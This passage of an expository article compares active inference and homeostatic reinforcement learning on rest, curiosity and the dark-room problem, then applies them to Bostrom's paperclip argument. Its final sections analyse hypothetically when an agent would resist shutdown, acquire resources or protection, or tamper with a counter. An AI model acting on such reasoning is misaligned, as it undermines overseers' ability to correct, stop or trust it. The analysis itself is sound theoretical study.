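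The agent also has to infer how hungry and thirsty it is from unreliable signals. When each signal was correct 65 percent of the time, the agent survived all 60 steps in about 20 percent of trials. Survival rose to 41 percent when the signal for the need the agent believed most urgent was correct 90 percent of the time and the other signals were less accurate. Favouring the least urgent need instead led to lower survival than treating all needs equally. Even a planner that knew how the environment worked survived only about 66 percent of the time, so many of the deaths reflect the difficulty of the task. Survival rates don't measure how often the agent chose to stand still, but they do show that starting out satisfied gave it very little time to rest.

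A follow-up, *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026), made lack of oxygen fatal as well. The agent must go underwater to drink, where it loses two levels of oxygen per step, and it recovers only one per step on land. The new version also tested preferences that change with need, so the agent prefers water more strongly as its estimate of its thirst rises and less strongly after it drinks. The temperature agent needed no such adjustment, because the pull of a fixed preferred temperature weakens as the agent approaches it.

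With fixed preferences and equally reliable signals, the agent survived for an average of 56 percent of a 120-step episode. Changing preferences raised this to 67 percent, sharpening the most urgent signal raised it to 83 percent, and doing both raised it to 94 percent. The gain from changing preferences alone was uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 27. On 72 further layouts, both changes improved average survival, but changing preferences didn't bring the predicted benefit on the hardest layouts.

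Changing preferences also kept the agent's most endangered need further from its fatal level. The agent experienced fewer levels of need, so it learned a worse overall model of its own bodily signals, though a slightly better one for the levels it visited. None of the agents had an incentive to fill these gaps, because the experimenters left out the part of epistemic value that rewards learning about the model.

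### A reward for reducing a drive

Reinforcement learning has its own account of bodily regulation. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, begin with a drive, a number that measures how far an animal's needs are from their target levels. The reward for an action is the resulting fall in drive, which can be called a satiation reward:

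r = D(before) − D(after)

Food is rewarding to a hungry animal because it lowers the drive. The drive is zero at the set point. Eating more overshoots that point and counts as a punishment.

The theory is closely related to active inference. Keramati and Gutkin propose that drive is equivalent to surprise, the negative log probability of finding the organism in a given state. For the temperature agent, the negative log preference is half the squared distance from the set point, apart from a constant. If the drive is also half the squared distance, being half a unit too cold gives a drive of 0.125, as before.

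The two accounts differ on how an agent should respond to noise, though. Expected drive rises with any uncertainty about temperature, so an agent rewarded for reducing drive would avoid the unreliable heater that the active-inference agent gives something up to use. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent choosing between two compartments that supplied the same energy on average, one steadily and the other erratically. It learned to prefer the steady supply, because rare large deviations raise drive more than frequent small ones.

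They also modelled an experiment in which thirsty animals pecked a key for water. Pecking rose as the animals learned what the key did, then fell as their thirst eased. The simulated agent showed the same pattern and stopped seeking water when it reached its set point. In another simulation, the internal state kept running down, so the agent kept pressing a lever at a steady rate to stay close to its set point. When each press began to deliver only an eighth as much, the agent pressed in a burst until it had caught up, then settled at a higher rate than before.

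A further simulation had no idle action, so agents had to raise or lower their internal state by one unit on every trial. They started 30 units from the set point. Across 100,000 simulated agents, the average state converged on the set point, but individual agents continued to wander around it. None strayed more than 61 units away in 1,500 trials.

The theory can also produce preparation with a fixed set point. In one experiment, animals received a cue before each daily injection of ethanol, which lowered their body temperature. This drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the animals received the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response, because warming up at the cue reduced its later deviation from the set point. This only weakly favors planning over a moving set point as the explanation,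 since a set point that rose at the cue would predict the same overshoot.

### Why the total reward has a ceiling

A satiation reward has a limit that an ordinary reward lacks. Let D₀ be the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and D₃ the drives after each of three steps. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay. The total discounted reward, or return, is

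(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃)

Each drive between the first and the last appears twice, once as a loss and once as a later gain. Collecting the terms gives

D₀ − (1 − γ)D₁ − γ(1 − γ)D₂ − γ²D₃

A drive can't be negative, so the terms after D₀ can only reduce the total, and the return cannot exceed the starting drive. The same cancellation, known as telescoping, works for any number of steps. Keramati and Gutkin used it for paths that end at the set point, where it implies that the path with the greatest discounted reward also has the least discounted drive. Metoyer (2026), who trained reinforcement learners on such a reward in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, states the bound for any behaviour and any episode length.

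An agent that discounts future reward does worse if it makes itself hungry to enjoy a larger meal. Let h be the distance from the set point and h² the drive, with reward equal to the reduction in drive. Going straight from h = 0.5 to 0 gives a reward of 0.25. Going up to 1 first gives −0.75, then 1 a step later. At a discount factor of 0.9, the detour gives −0.75 + 0.9 = 0.15. This is 0.1 less than the direct route because the deprivation is penalized immediately and the relief is rewarded later.

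Without discounting, both routes give a total reward of 0.25. Keramati and Gutkin argue that animals therefore need to discount future rewards, or they would have no reason to avoid a dangerous detour that ended in the same place. Their argument assumes that reward comes from changes in drive. An agent that is penalized for its level of drive at every step, as the active-inference agent is, avoids the detour even without discounting.

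A ceiling on reward doesn't make an agent stop either. Suppose the temperature agent instead receives a satiation reward, with half the squared deviation as its drive, a discount factor of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.2 for heating. If it starts at the set point, its starting drive is zero, so it can never make an overall gain and can only limit its losses. Its return over an endless future is −23.75 if it never heats, −1.01 if it idles once between heatings, −0.81 if it idles twice and −0.86 if it idles three times. It therefore heats every third step, forever. It waits longer between heatings than the active-inference agent because discounted satiation reward gives each step's drive a weight of only 0.1, while the heating penalty counts in full.

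The ceiling applies only if all reward comes from actual falls in drive. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T for very palatable food, which the agent receives even when it isn't hungry. With a squared drive, this has the same effect on the value of eating as raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the food's nutritional content. But the agent doesn't lose the bonus when its body uses up the meal. Each time the agent uses up one meal and eats another, its drive returns to where it started and it has gained T, so its undiscounted reward can grow without limit. An agent that judges food by taste can also get reward from saccharin without lowering its drive.

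### Whether one reward can represent several needs

Keramati and Gutkin combine all of an animal's needs into one drive, so one need can affect the value of relieving another. Suppose the drive is the square root of h₁⁴ + h₂⁴, where h₁ is thirst and h₂ is hunger. Reducing thirst from 1 to 0 lowers the drive by 1 when hunger is 0, but by only 0.12 when hunger is 2. Severe hunger therefore makes drinking less attractive, which is consistent with experiments in which one deprivation suppressed the motivation to satisfy another.

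Researchers disagree about the limits of this approach. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in 2021 that a scalar reward, a single number at each step, can represent weighted combinations of objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) replies that an agent with a separate reward for each objective can learn about goals it might have later while pursuing its present one. If the agent receives only the total, it can't readily tell how much came from food and how much from water, which matters if their relative importance changes.

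Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept that having many needs doesn't by itself rule out scalar reward. A fixed drive function can combine the needs, and if their importance depends on circumstances, the designer can include those circumstances in the state. Hamidi and Deacon object that many needs have fatal limits, so an organism has to keep them within bounds, which is different from trading them off.

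Suppose foraging brings in one unit of food per step and carries a 4 percent risk of death, while resting brings in nothing and carries no risk. The organism wants as much food as possible with an average risk of no more than 2 percent. Always foraging breaks the limit, so always resting is better. Foraging half the time is better still, because it brings in half a unit of food per step on average and stays within the limit. Mixing foraging with rest therefore reverses the preference, which violates Independence, one of five axioms that Bowling and colleagues proved necessary for a reward function to represent a set of preferences. A scalar reward can subtract a penalty for risk, but then the agent always forages, always rests or, at exactly one penalty, is indifferent between them. No penalty makes foraging half the time the only best choice.

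A defender of scalar reward could add the risk taken so far to the state and penalise the agent heavily for exceeding a risk limit. The agent would then alternate between foraging and resting without having to choose at random. This works when the agent repeats the choice and can track its risk, but not when it chooses only once. Hamidi and Deacon also cite a proof by Miura that multidimensional rewards can express strictly more goals than scalar ones. They also cite simulations by Dulberg and colleagues in which agents made up of competing "selves" did better in complex, changing environments than agents with a single reward.

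Expected free energy is also a single number, but part of this objection doesn't apply to it because it isn't an expected reward. An expected reward can never rank a gamble above both of its possible outcomes, whereas the robot's score ranked re-docking above both certain arrival on the dock and certain arrival on the floor. Fatal limits are still awkward because if C gives death a probability of zero, every action with any chance of death has infinite risk, and the agent can't distinguish a small danger from a large one.

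Treating a need as a limit also changes how an agent behaves near the set point. An agent that only has to keep its temperature within 1.2 units of the set point has no reason to heat when it is 0.5 units too cold. If it loses 0.5 units per step, it can idle for two steps from the set point before it has to act. If heating carried no penalty, this agent would have no basis for choosing between heating and idling on those two steps, while an agent with a Gaussian preference would heat on both.

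## Avoiding surprise in a dark room

The temperature agent had to keep acting because its body kept losing heat. An agent whose surroundings met all its needs would not have this reason to act. A long-standing objection to active inference is that such an agent should find the dullest place available and stay there.

The dark-room objection challenges the free-energy principle, the theory behind active inference, which holds that living things keep the surprise of their sensations low. Surprise is the negative log probability of an observation under the agent's model, so an observation with a probability of 0.05 has a surprise of ln 20, or 3.00 nats. A dark, silent room gives the same sensation at every moment. An agent that only avoids surprise should therefore go to the nearest dark room and never leave, but people and most other animals don't do this.

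Hunger alone doesn't explain why an agent that minimizes surprise would leave a dark room. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, repeat the philosopher Colin Klein's point that hunger in a dark room is easy to predict, because it gets worse until the agent dies. If surprise is all that matters, an agent that expects this has no reason to get up and eat.

### Surprise depends on what a creature expects

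*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Friston replies that the objection confuses two quantities. The entropy of the sensations, H(s), measures how varied they are and is low in a dark room for any creature. The average surprise given a model, H(s | m), also depends on what the creature expects. A creature that expects a varied world will find the dark room surprising and leave, while an animal that evolved to live in caves will not.

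To test this reply, suppose a creature can sit in the dark or go outdoors, where it sees one of several equally likely scenes at each step. The table compares three creatures. The risk calculation uses each creature's expectations as its preference distribution C, and all figures are in nats.

| What the creature expects | Surprise in the dark | Average surprise outdoors | Risk in the dark | Risk outdoors |
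|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness 0.05, ten scenes sharing 0.95 | 3.00 | 2.35 | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| Darkness 0.05, a hundred scenes sharing 0.95 | 3.00 | 4.66 | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| Darkness 0.95, ten scenes sharing 0.05 | 0.05 | 5.30 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The first and third creatures behave as Friston describes. The second is a problem for him. It expects to be in the dark only one step in twenty, but each of its hundred scenes is so improbable that the outdoors surprises it more than the dark room does. If it only minimised average surprise, it would stay inside. (A creature that could predict each scene from the one before would be less surprised outdoors, so this depends on how good its model is.)

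Risk avoids this problem because it subtracts the entropy of the predicted outcomes, so it doesn't penalise the agent for variety it expects. An agent that minimises risk leaves the dark room in the first two cases. The reply therefore works better for active-inference agents that use expected free energy than for an agent that literally avoids surprise.

### The objection moves to the choice of preferences

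Thornton objects in the dialogue that the reply can explain too much. He imagines four camera robots at a football match that all see a pink blob. All four minimise surprise, but they assign probabilities differently. One crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view of the blob's edge. Another expects to see blobs and does nothing. A third wanders the stadium until it finds a tartan flag, whose pattern suits its expectations about neighbouring pixels. The last recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. If any of these behaviours counts as reducing surprise, we can predict little from the principle about what an agent will do until someone specifies its model.

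Friston answers that evolution, or the robots' designer, would select the model with the lowest average free energy. Clark objects that this comparison needs a niche (a job for the robots to do) and a period over which to average. He doesn't see how the principle supplies either. Friston and colleagues don't settle this disagreement.

Sun and Firestone compare the reply to behaviourism. When the linguist Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves without any reward, the psychologist B.F. Skinner answered that they were rewarding themselves. An account that says people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will leave could explain any behaviour in the same way.

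Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, respond that the relevant predictions are optimistic. A body keeps predicting adequate blood sugar during a famine, and the resulting error drives it to look for food. They also claim the theory is testable, because once a scientist has specified an organism, its initial expectations and its niche, everything else must follow from minimising long-term prediction error.

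In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone (2020) imagine a "Homeostatic Room" with a drip for nutrients, a thermostat, and equipment for every other bodily need. A creature that expects only bodily stability should be content there, but most people would still want to leave. If the theory adds predictions about seeing friends and going on hikes, it has reintroduced desires and called them predictions.

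They also point out that pessimistic predictions aren't usually self-fulfilling. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may bring less cash to prevent it, whereas a self-fulfilling prediction would lead them to drink more.

The agents in the earlier sections avoid this last difficulty because they keep predictions and preferences in separate distributions. The drinker's predicted distribution Q can give drunkenness a high probability while the preferred distribution C gives it a low one, and this mismatch is a reason to leave the cash at home. But Q then closely resembles a belief and C a desire, and Sun and Firestone's opponents hoped to do without that distinction.

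The reply therefore refutes the claim that every such agent must end up in a dark room. It doesn't explain why a particular agent leaves, because that depends on C. If C covers only bodily needs, an agent in the Homeostatic Room has nothing to correct. If those needs would be met equally well outside, its preferences give it no reason to stay or leave.

### Curiosity in a room that meets every need

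*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* separates why agents avoid impoverished surroundings from why they explore new ones. Preferences can explain the avoidance. The usual explanation for exploration is epistemic value, the information an agent expects to gain.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, answer the dark-room objection by arguing that an agent trying to predict well over a long period must first learn about its world, even if leaving the room makes its predictions worse for a while. Sun and Firestone reply that nobody has said how long this period is, and that it could be a day or a lifetime. They also mention people who replay a favourite song they know by heart, and a terminally ill patient who finally takes a long-planned trip. Neither has much to gain from better predictions later, so an active-inference account has to explain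 these cases by the agent's preferences (C).

But when an agent's options satisfy its preferences equally, even a little epistemic value decides what it does. Suppose a coin lies heads up on the table in the Homeostatic Room. The agent doesn't know the coin's bias, meaning its probability of landing heads, and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. C assigns heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each. The agent can leave the coin alone or toss it, and its body is fine either way.

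Both options have an expected negative log preference of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The agent learns nothing by leaving the coin alone, so that option's expected free energy G is 0.693 nats.

Tossing the coin is informative. Before the toss, the agent gives each face a probability of 0.5, so its uncertainty about the result is also 0.693 nats. If it knew the bias, it would usually be less uncertain, because a coin with a bias near 0 or 1 is easy to predict. Its uncertainty would then average exactly 0.5 nats over all biases. The difference, 0.193 nats, is what the agent expects to learn about the bias from one toss. The toss therefore has a G of 0.500, and the agent prefers it.

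This is exploration after satisfaction. No need drives the agent to toss the coin, and neither result is better for it than the other.

### Why curiosity runs down

The expected information gain from a coin toss falls as the agent collects evidence. The table shows this decline and how often the agent would choose to toss the coin at a precision of 10.

| Tosses seen so far | Expected gain from the next toss (nats) | Probability of tossing |
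|---|---|---|
| None | 0.193 | 0.87 |
| 1 head and 1 tail | 0.110 | 0.75 |
| 5 heads and 5 tails | 0.040 | 0.60 |
| 100 heads and 100 tails | 0.0025 | 0.51 |

After 200 tosses, the agent is still almost as unsure as ever whether the next one will be heads. But it now knows the coin is close to fair, so nearly all of that uncertainty is due to chance and another toss won't reduce it. *Novelty or Surprise?* draws the same distinction using the random "snow" on an untuned television. Any particular pattern of snow is very improbable, and therefore surprising in the technical sense, but a viewer who knows it is random learns nothing from watching more.

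After many tosses, the gain is roughly 1/(2n), where n is the number of tosses, so it halves each time n doubles but never reaches zero. Once the gain is small, an agent that samples actions with a softmax ends up tossing the coin about half the time, which is aimless action rather than exploration. An agent that always takes the action with the lowest score tosses the coin forever, because even a gain of 0.0025 nats is better than none.

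A small preference against effort changes this. If each toss adds a penalty of 0.01 nats to the score and the results split evenly, an agent that always takes the lowest-scoring action stops after about 48 tosses. So in a fixed world, an agent that seeks information can stop acting, but only if something else in the score favours resting.

The decline also depends on which quantities the model treats as hidden states. In the coin example, the agent learns only about the bias. If its model also treated the result of each toss as a hidden state, every toss would reveal that state and provide at least 0.693 nats of information, however well the agent knew the coin. The charging robot likewise learned a hidden state, where it had landed, each time it re-docked. It gained 0.325 nats each time, however often it repeated this.

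### What renews curiosity

If the world changes, what an agent has learned goes out of date. Suppose a lamp in the corridor outside the Homeostatic Room switches between on and off with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent can look through the door to see whether the lamp is on, and has no preference either way. Immediately after looking, it is certain. One step later, another look would be worth 0.325 nats. After two steps without looking, it would be worth 0.471 nats, and after five, 0.638. The value keeps rising towards 0.693, the value of a look when the agent has no idea whether the lamp is on.

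If looking carries a penalty of 0.4 nats, an agent that plans one step ahead looks once every two steps as long as the lamp keeps switching. This is the same pattern as the temperature agent's heating, except that uncertainty builds up between actions instead of cold.

A model that needs relearning has a similar effect. If the coin's bias might drift, the agent should give old tosses less weight. Suppose it reduces the weight of all earlier evidence by 5 percent before each toss. That evidence is then never worth more than about 19 tosses, and for a coin that stays close to fair, the value of another toss levels off near 0.026 nats instead of falling towards zero. This is above the penalty of 0.01, so the agent never stops tossing.

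Friston and colleagues argue that, in general, avoiding surprise requires an agent to anticipate "a changing and itinerant world", so its model must predict that it will wander through many sensations. That is plausible for an animal in the wild, but the Homeostatic Room is designed to stay the same. An agent that has learned everything about the room and expects no change has no information left to seek there.

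### Whether curiosity follows from first principles

Seth and three colleagues write in a letter that the terms promoting exploration arise naturally from the mathematics and are not added ad hoc. Three of the four cast doubt on this claim in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, the paper by Millidge and colleagues on the origin of the score.

The usual derivation of expected free energy begins with variational free energy, an upper bound on surprise. An agent minimises variational free energy when it interprets an observation it already has. The quantity is lower when the agent's beliefs explain the observation well, and higher when the agent has to move those beliefs far from where they were. According to this argument, agents must minimise free energy, so when they plan they must also expect to minimise it in the future. Expected free energy is supposed to be the quantity they minimise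 when planning.

Millidge and colleagues extend free energy to the future directly and get the "free energy of the future", which differs from expected free energy. It keeps the penalty for changing beliefs, and epistemic value measures the expected change in beliefs, so an agent with this objective tries to learn as little as possible. Expected free energy equals the free energy of the future minus the expected information gain, so on this account agents are curious because the definition subtracts that gain. Expected free energy is also generally a lower bound on expected surprise, so reducing it doesn't guarantee less surprise.

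Another proposed objective, the free energy of the expected future, is the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the one it desires, over states and observations together. It has a simple justification and, like expected free energy, includes a term that rewards gaining information.

The coin example shows what each objective implies for a satisfied agent. The agent now has a second coin, which it knows is fair. Tossing either coin matches its preferences exactly, because the agent predicts heads with probability 0.5 for both.

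| Action | Expected free energy | Free energy of the future | Free energy of the expected future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the coins alone | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Toss the coin it knows to be fair | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Toss the coin with unknown bias | 0.500 | 0.886 | 0 |

An agent using expected free energy chooses the unknown coin and explores, while one using the free energy of the future avoids that coin and is indifferent between the other two actions. But the second agent's score of 0.886 for the unknown coin depends on how preferences enter the model. For the free energy of the future, Millidge and colleagues express preferences as probabilities of observations given the state, while for expected free energy they use overall probabilities of observations. If they used overall probabilities for both, the second agent's score for the unknown coin would fall to 0.693 in this example,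 and it would be indifferent to learning instead of averse to it.

With the free energy of the expected future as its objective, the agent tosses a coin but scores both coins equally. Millidge and colleagues write that agents with this objective will show the same epistemic behaviour as agents with expected free energy, because the information terms are identical. But the objective's other term is 0.193 nats larger for the unknown coin, which cancels the 0.193 nats of information the agent expects to gain by tossing it. Because the objective is a divergence, an agent that has matched its preferences can't improve its score by learning. The argument that agents lose motivation once their preferences are satisfied therefore applies much better to this objective than to expected free energy. The agent still tosses a coin, though, because leaving both alone scores worse than tossing either one.

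Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, approach the dispute by asking whether four common formulations can all come from one definition. These are risk over observations plus ambiguity, risk over states plus ambiguity, information gain with expected preference, and the entropy of future states combined with an expected energy. If the definition is risk over observations plus ambiguity, the information-gain version equals it and the other two are upper bounds on it. If the definition is risk over states plus ambiguity, only the entropy version follows. But the state-based definition has a justification, while a later version of the paper says that nobody has given a rigorous one for the observation-based definition. Champion and colleagues add that other work has proposed a unification for systems without random fluctuations.

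The observation-based definition also restricts what an agent can consistently prefer. In one example, a sensor gives the right reading 60 percent of the time in each of two states, and the designer wants preferences of 0.8 and 0.2 over the readings. This would require preferences of 2 and −1 over the states, which are impossible as probabilities. The agent can therefore never satisfy its preferences over the readings. Even if it is certain to be in the better state, it predicts the preferred reading with probability 0.6, which leaves a risk of 0.105 nats.

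Under the state-based definition, the dark-room problem returns for a satisfied agent. Suppose the agent can either look at the corridor lamp, which is equally likely to be on or off, or face a wall that is always dark. It has no preference among the possible states, so both actions have the same risk and it chooses the one with less ambiguity. Facing the wall has no ambiguity, because the wall looks dark whether the lamp is on or off. Looking at the lamp has none either if the view is clear, so the agent is indifferent between the two actions, even though only looking at the lamp would teach it something. If its view of the lamp were right only 90 percent of the time, looking would have an ambiguity of 0.325 nats, and the agent would prefer the wall.

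An agent with preferences over observations would look at the lamp in both cases if it were equally content to see a lit lamp, an unlit lamp or a dark wall. An agent with no preference among states, however, implicitly prefers to see the dark wall half the time, because the wall looks the same whether the lamp is on or off. A designer who wants a satisfied agent to look out of the room therefore has to make it indifferent between observations rather than states.

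## A finite goal that may not have been met

The agents in the earlier sections could usually tell whether they had reached their preferred outcome. The robot could sense that it was on its dock, and the temperature agent read its temperature directly. But an agent with a finite task may never be certain that it has finished, and that doubt can be a reason to keep acting.

Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI running a paperclip factory would have reason to keep acting even if its goal were to make a fixed number of paperclips, such as one million, rather than as many as possible. He writes that a reasonable AI "never assigns exactly zero probability to it having failed to achieve its goal", so counting the paperclips again always has a higher expected value than halting. More reliable counts need more equipment, and the AI could go on building it, harming humanity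 in the process. Bostrom calls this failure "infrastructure profusion".

He allows for exceptions if the AI's goal penalises plans with very wide effects or its motivation is "of a special kind". An active-inference agent might have such a motivation, because a divergence can reach zero even if the agent is not certain it has succeeded.

### The value of another count

Suppose an agent is asked to make a million paperclips and believes with probability 0.99 that it has. A recount would detect a shortfall, if there were one, with probability 0.99, and the agent would then make the missing paperclips. One recount therefore raises the probability of success to 0.9999.

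A reward-maximising agent that receives 1 for success and 0 for failure gains 0.0099 in expected reward from this recount. It gains only because it can repair a shortfall, since counting doesn't change how many paperclips there are. A second recount adds 0.000099, and a third about a millionth. All recounts together can't add more than 0.01, but each adds more than halting would, so an agent with no better use for its time never stops.

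Even a small penalty for effort changes this. If each recount subtracted a thousandth of the reward, the agent would recount once and stop. If it subtracted a millionth, the agent would recount twice. *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, an online discussion of the problem, quotes a paper in which Bostrom says explicitly that an agent whose goal is only 32 paperclips could still acquire resources without limit "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so". The argument therefore depends on how little effort checking would take a very capable machine, and on whether the agent has anything else to do.

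An active-inference agent faces the same choice differently. Let its preference distribution C give success a probability of 0.99 and failure 0.01, and consider risk alone for now. If the agent stops, its predicted distribution matches C and the risk is zero. If it recounts, the risk is

0.9999 ln(0.9999/0.99) + 0.0001 ln(0.0001/0.01) = 0.0095 nats

Making success more certain would slightly raise the score, so an agent that always takes the lowest-scoring action stops here, with a 1% chance that it has failed.

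But the penalty is so small that it barely influences an agent that samples its actions. At a precision of 10, such an agent stops with probability 0.52 and recounts with probability 0.48. An agent that is already 0.9999 sure of success would also improve its score by handling the paperclips carelessly enough to have about a 1 percent chance of losing one, which is the same quirk that made the robot re-dock.

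### Preferences close to certainty

A designer who really wants the paperclips will probably set C higher than 0.99. The table shows what happens to the first recount, with risks in nats.

| Probability that C gives to success | Risk if the agent stops at 0.99 | Risk if it recounts once | Option with lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.0095 | Stop |
| 0.999 | 0.0141 | 0.0007 | Recount |
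| 0.9999 | 0.0362 | 0 | Recount |
| 0.999999 | 0.0822 | 0.0004 | Recount |
| 1 | Infinite | Infinite | Neither |

The agent switches from stopping to recounting when C assigns success a probability above about 0.996. Above that threshold, it makes the same first choice as the reward-maximising agent, as expected from the result that an active-inference agent with sharp enough preferences becomes a reward-maximising agent.

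The agent still stops recounting as long as C gives failure some probability. If C gives success a probability of 0.999999, two recounts bring the agent's prediction into line with its preferences, and a third would raise its risk. If C gives failure a probability of one in a trillion, the agent recounts five times. If C gives success a probability of exactly 1, no number of recounts is enough, and the agent can't rank its options because they all have infinite risk.

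A preference for rest protects against endless recounting much better than a careful choice of C. The earlier robot preferred using no power to using some by four to one. If the paperclip agent has the same preference, each recount adds 1.386 nats to its score, far more than any reduction in the table. The first recount would be worthwhile only if C gave failure a probability below about 10⁻⁶³. But a penalty on effort also stops a reward-maximising agent, so this protection isn't specific to active inference.

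### Counting out of curiosity

Expected free energy also rewards information, which a count provides. Suppose a perfect count would reveal whether the number is right but leave no chance to correct it. An agent that is 99 percent sure of success has 0.056 nats of uncertainty, all of which the count would remove. If the agent has equal preferences for reading "complete", reading "short" and seeing no reading, counting improves its score by 0.056 nats, so it counts even though it has no practical use for the answer.

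If a count is perfect and the world hasn't changed, counting again provides no information. If the count is right only 99 percent of the time, the first count provides an expected 0.041 nats of information, and a second, after the first has come out "complete", provides about 0.0005. No real count is perfect, so Bostrom's doubt remains here too, but an agent's curiosity about a fixed fact falls quickly as it repeats the count.

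The agent gains less from looking if it would dislike a reading of "short". Once that reading is more than about 270 times less preferred than the others, the 1 percent chance of seeing it outweighs the value of the information, and the agent prefers not to look. An observer might think the agent is content, but it is only avoiding bad news about a task it may have failed. An agent that plans far enough ahead to include repairs does have a reason to look. It might also consider tampering with the counter, which would change the reading but not the number of paperclips.

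### Whether a satisfied agent seeks resources and security

Endless counting is one case of a more general worry, known as instrumental convergence, that an agent with almost any goal will want resources, influence and its own survival as means to that goal. *What power seeking theorems do not show*, by Thorstad, quotes Bostrom's statement of this thesis, that some aims "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for a wide range of goals. Thorstad disputes the use of the thesis in leading arguments that AI systems will seek power.

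Active inference gives a separate reason for doubt. The thesis matters only if an agent wants a higher chance of success. The paperclip agent with C at 0.99 doesn't want a higher chance once it has reached 0.99, so more factories and computers wouldn't satisfy its preferences any better.

The agent does have a reason to protect the paperclips it has. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that thieves will take them. The agent's predicted probability of success falls to 0.792, and its risk rises from zero to 0.455 nats. A simple lock would reduce the chance of theft to 1 percent and the risk to 0.0038. A fortress with constant inspections would prevent theft and correct old miscounts, which would raise the probability of success to 0.9999 but leave a risk of 0.0095. The agent chooses the lock because its risk is lower. A reward-maximising agent that isn't penalised for effort chooses the fortress,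 because its expected reward is 0.0198 higher than the lock's.

The same reasoning applies to shutdown. If the paperclips are equally safe without the agent, it has no reason to resist being switched off, because shutdown doesn't affect anything that C covers. If the agent is the only thing protecting the paperclips, it does have a reason to resist. An agent with a bounded goal still has an incentive to protect a good position even when it has none to improve on it, and if it expects many threats, it may want a great deal of protection.

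Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, argues that active inference accounts for the classical instrumental goals instead of avoiding them. The paper describes an agent as a balance between curiosity and empowerment. Empowerment measures how much information an agent's actions can carry into its future sensor states, so it is high when the agent has many options and each has a predictable result. Kapelko assigns resource acquisition and freedom from interference to empowerment, and self-preservation to both drives. Three other goals, including technological perfection and self-improvement, fall under one drive or the other. Kapelko found no instrumental goal that the two drives couldn't describe.

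This is weak support for the claim that active-inference agents seek power. Kapelko concedes that the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds" and that nobody has a precise list of instrumental goals. Kapelko also writes that agents try to maximise empowerment, but adds it to a loss that the agent is supposed to minimise. More importantly, standard expected free energy has no empowerment term. It favours uncertain outcomes whether or not the agent controls them. When the robot re-docks and lands at random on the dock or the floor, its score improves even though it has gained no control over where it lands.

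Epistemic value gives a better argument. C limits how much an agent can gain from its preferences, but not how much there is to learn. Suppose the agent could melt down its paperclips to build an instrument that answers yes-or-no questions, each of which it considers equally likely to go either way. Losing the paperclips for certain would raise its risk by 4.6 nats, and each answer would provide 0.693 nats of epistemic value. Seven answers would outweigh the loss, or 67 if the agent counted the loss over ten future steps. In a world with many open questions, an agent whose preferences were already satisfied could therefore still seek a lot of equipment in order to learn.

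A designer can weaken these incentives in several ways. *Superintelligence 12*, notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, mentions risk-averse preferences, short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil. All of these give the agent less reason to commit large amounts of resources. A deadline also helps. If the task is to have a million paperclips by noon, nothing the agent does after noon can change whether it succeeded. An active-inference agent could still go on investigating whether it had met the deadline, unless the deadline also ended its interest in information.

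The same notes quote the psychologist Steven Pinker, who objects that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting a domineering human temperament onto machines. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that intelligence brings ambition, but it doesn't answer the recounting argument, which applies to any agent with a small doubt about whether it has met its goal, spare resources and no reason to stop.

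### Agents that settle for enough

Some researchers replace maximisation with satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough. The agent's aspiration level sets what counts as good enough.

*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) analyses a simple version for an agent that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. The agent values each option by subtracting the aspiration level from the option's average reward, then multiplying the result by the share of past trials spent on that option. It chooses the option with the highest value.

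For example, suppose an agent with an aspiration level of 0.6 has tried option A 80 times, with an average reward of 0.7, and option B 20 times, with an average of 0.9. A is worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and B is worth 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the agent sticks with A although B's average reward is higher. If the level is raised to 0.95, which neither average reaches, A is worth −0.2 and B is worth −0.01, so the agent switches to B, the option it has tried less.

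If neither average ever reaches 0.95, the agent doesn't settle but approaches a pattern of taking A one time in six and B the rest, because only then are the two values equal. Shinriki and colleagues note that exploration continues whenever the aspiration level is unattainable, and in their simulations, adjusting the level to the evidence reduced the agent's losses. They also describe an earlier satisficing method in which the agent stops exploring once its chosen option meets the level with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With δ at 0.01, the paperclip agent's first count would meet that rule. In both methods, the satisfied agent stops looking for alternatives but still makes a choice on every trial.

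One could apply the same idea to Bostrom's agent by changing its goal from "make the paperclips" to "make them with probability at least p". *A Little Puzzle about Termination* asks whether this just moves the problem, since the agent can't be fully certain that it is p certain. It answers that the agent doesn't need that certainty. If the program halts when the agent's probability of success passes p, the agent only has to reach that probability and needn't know that it has.

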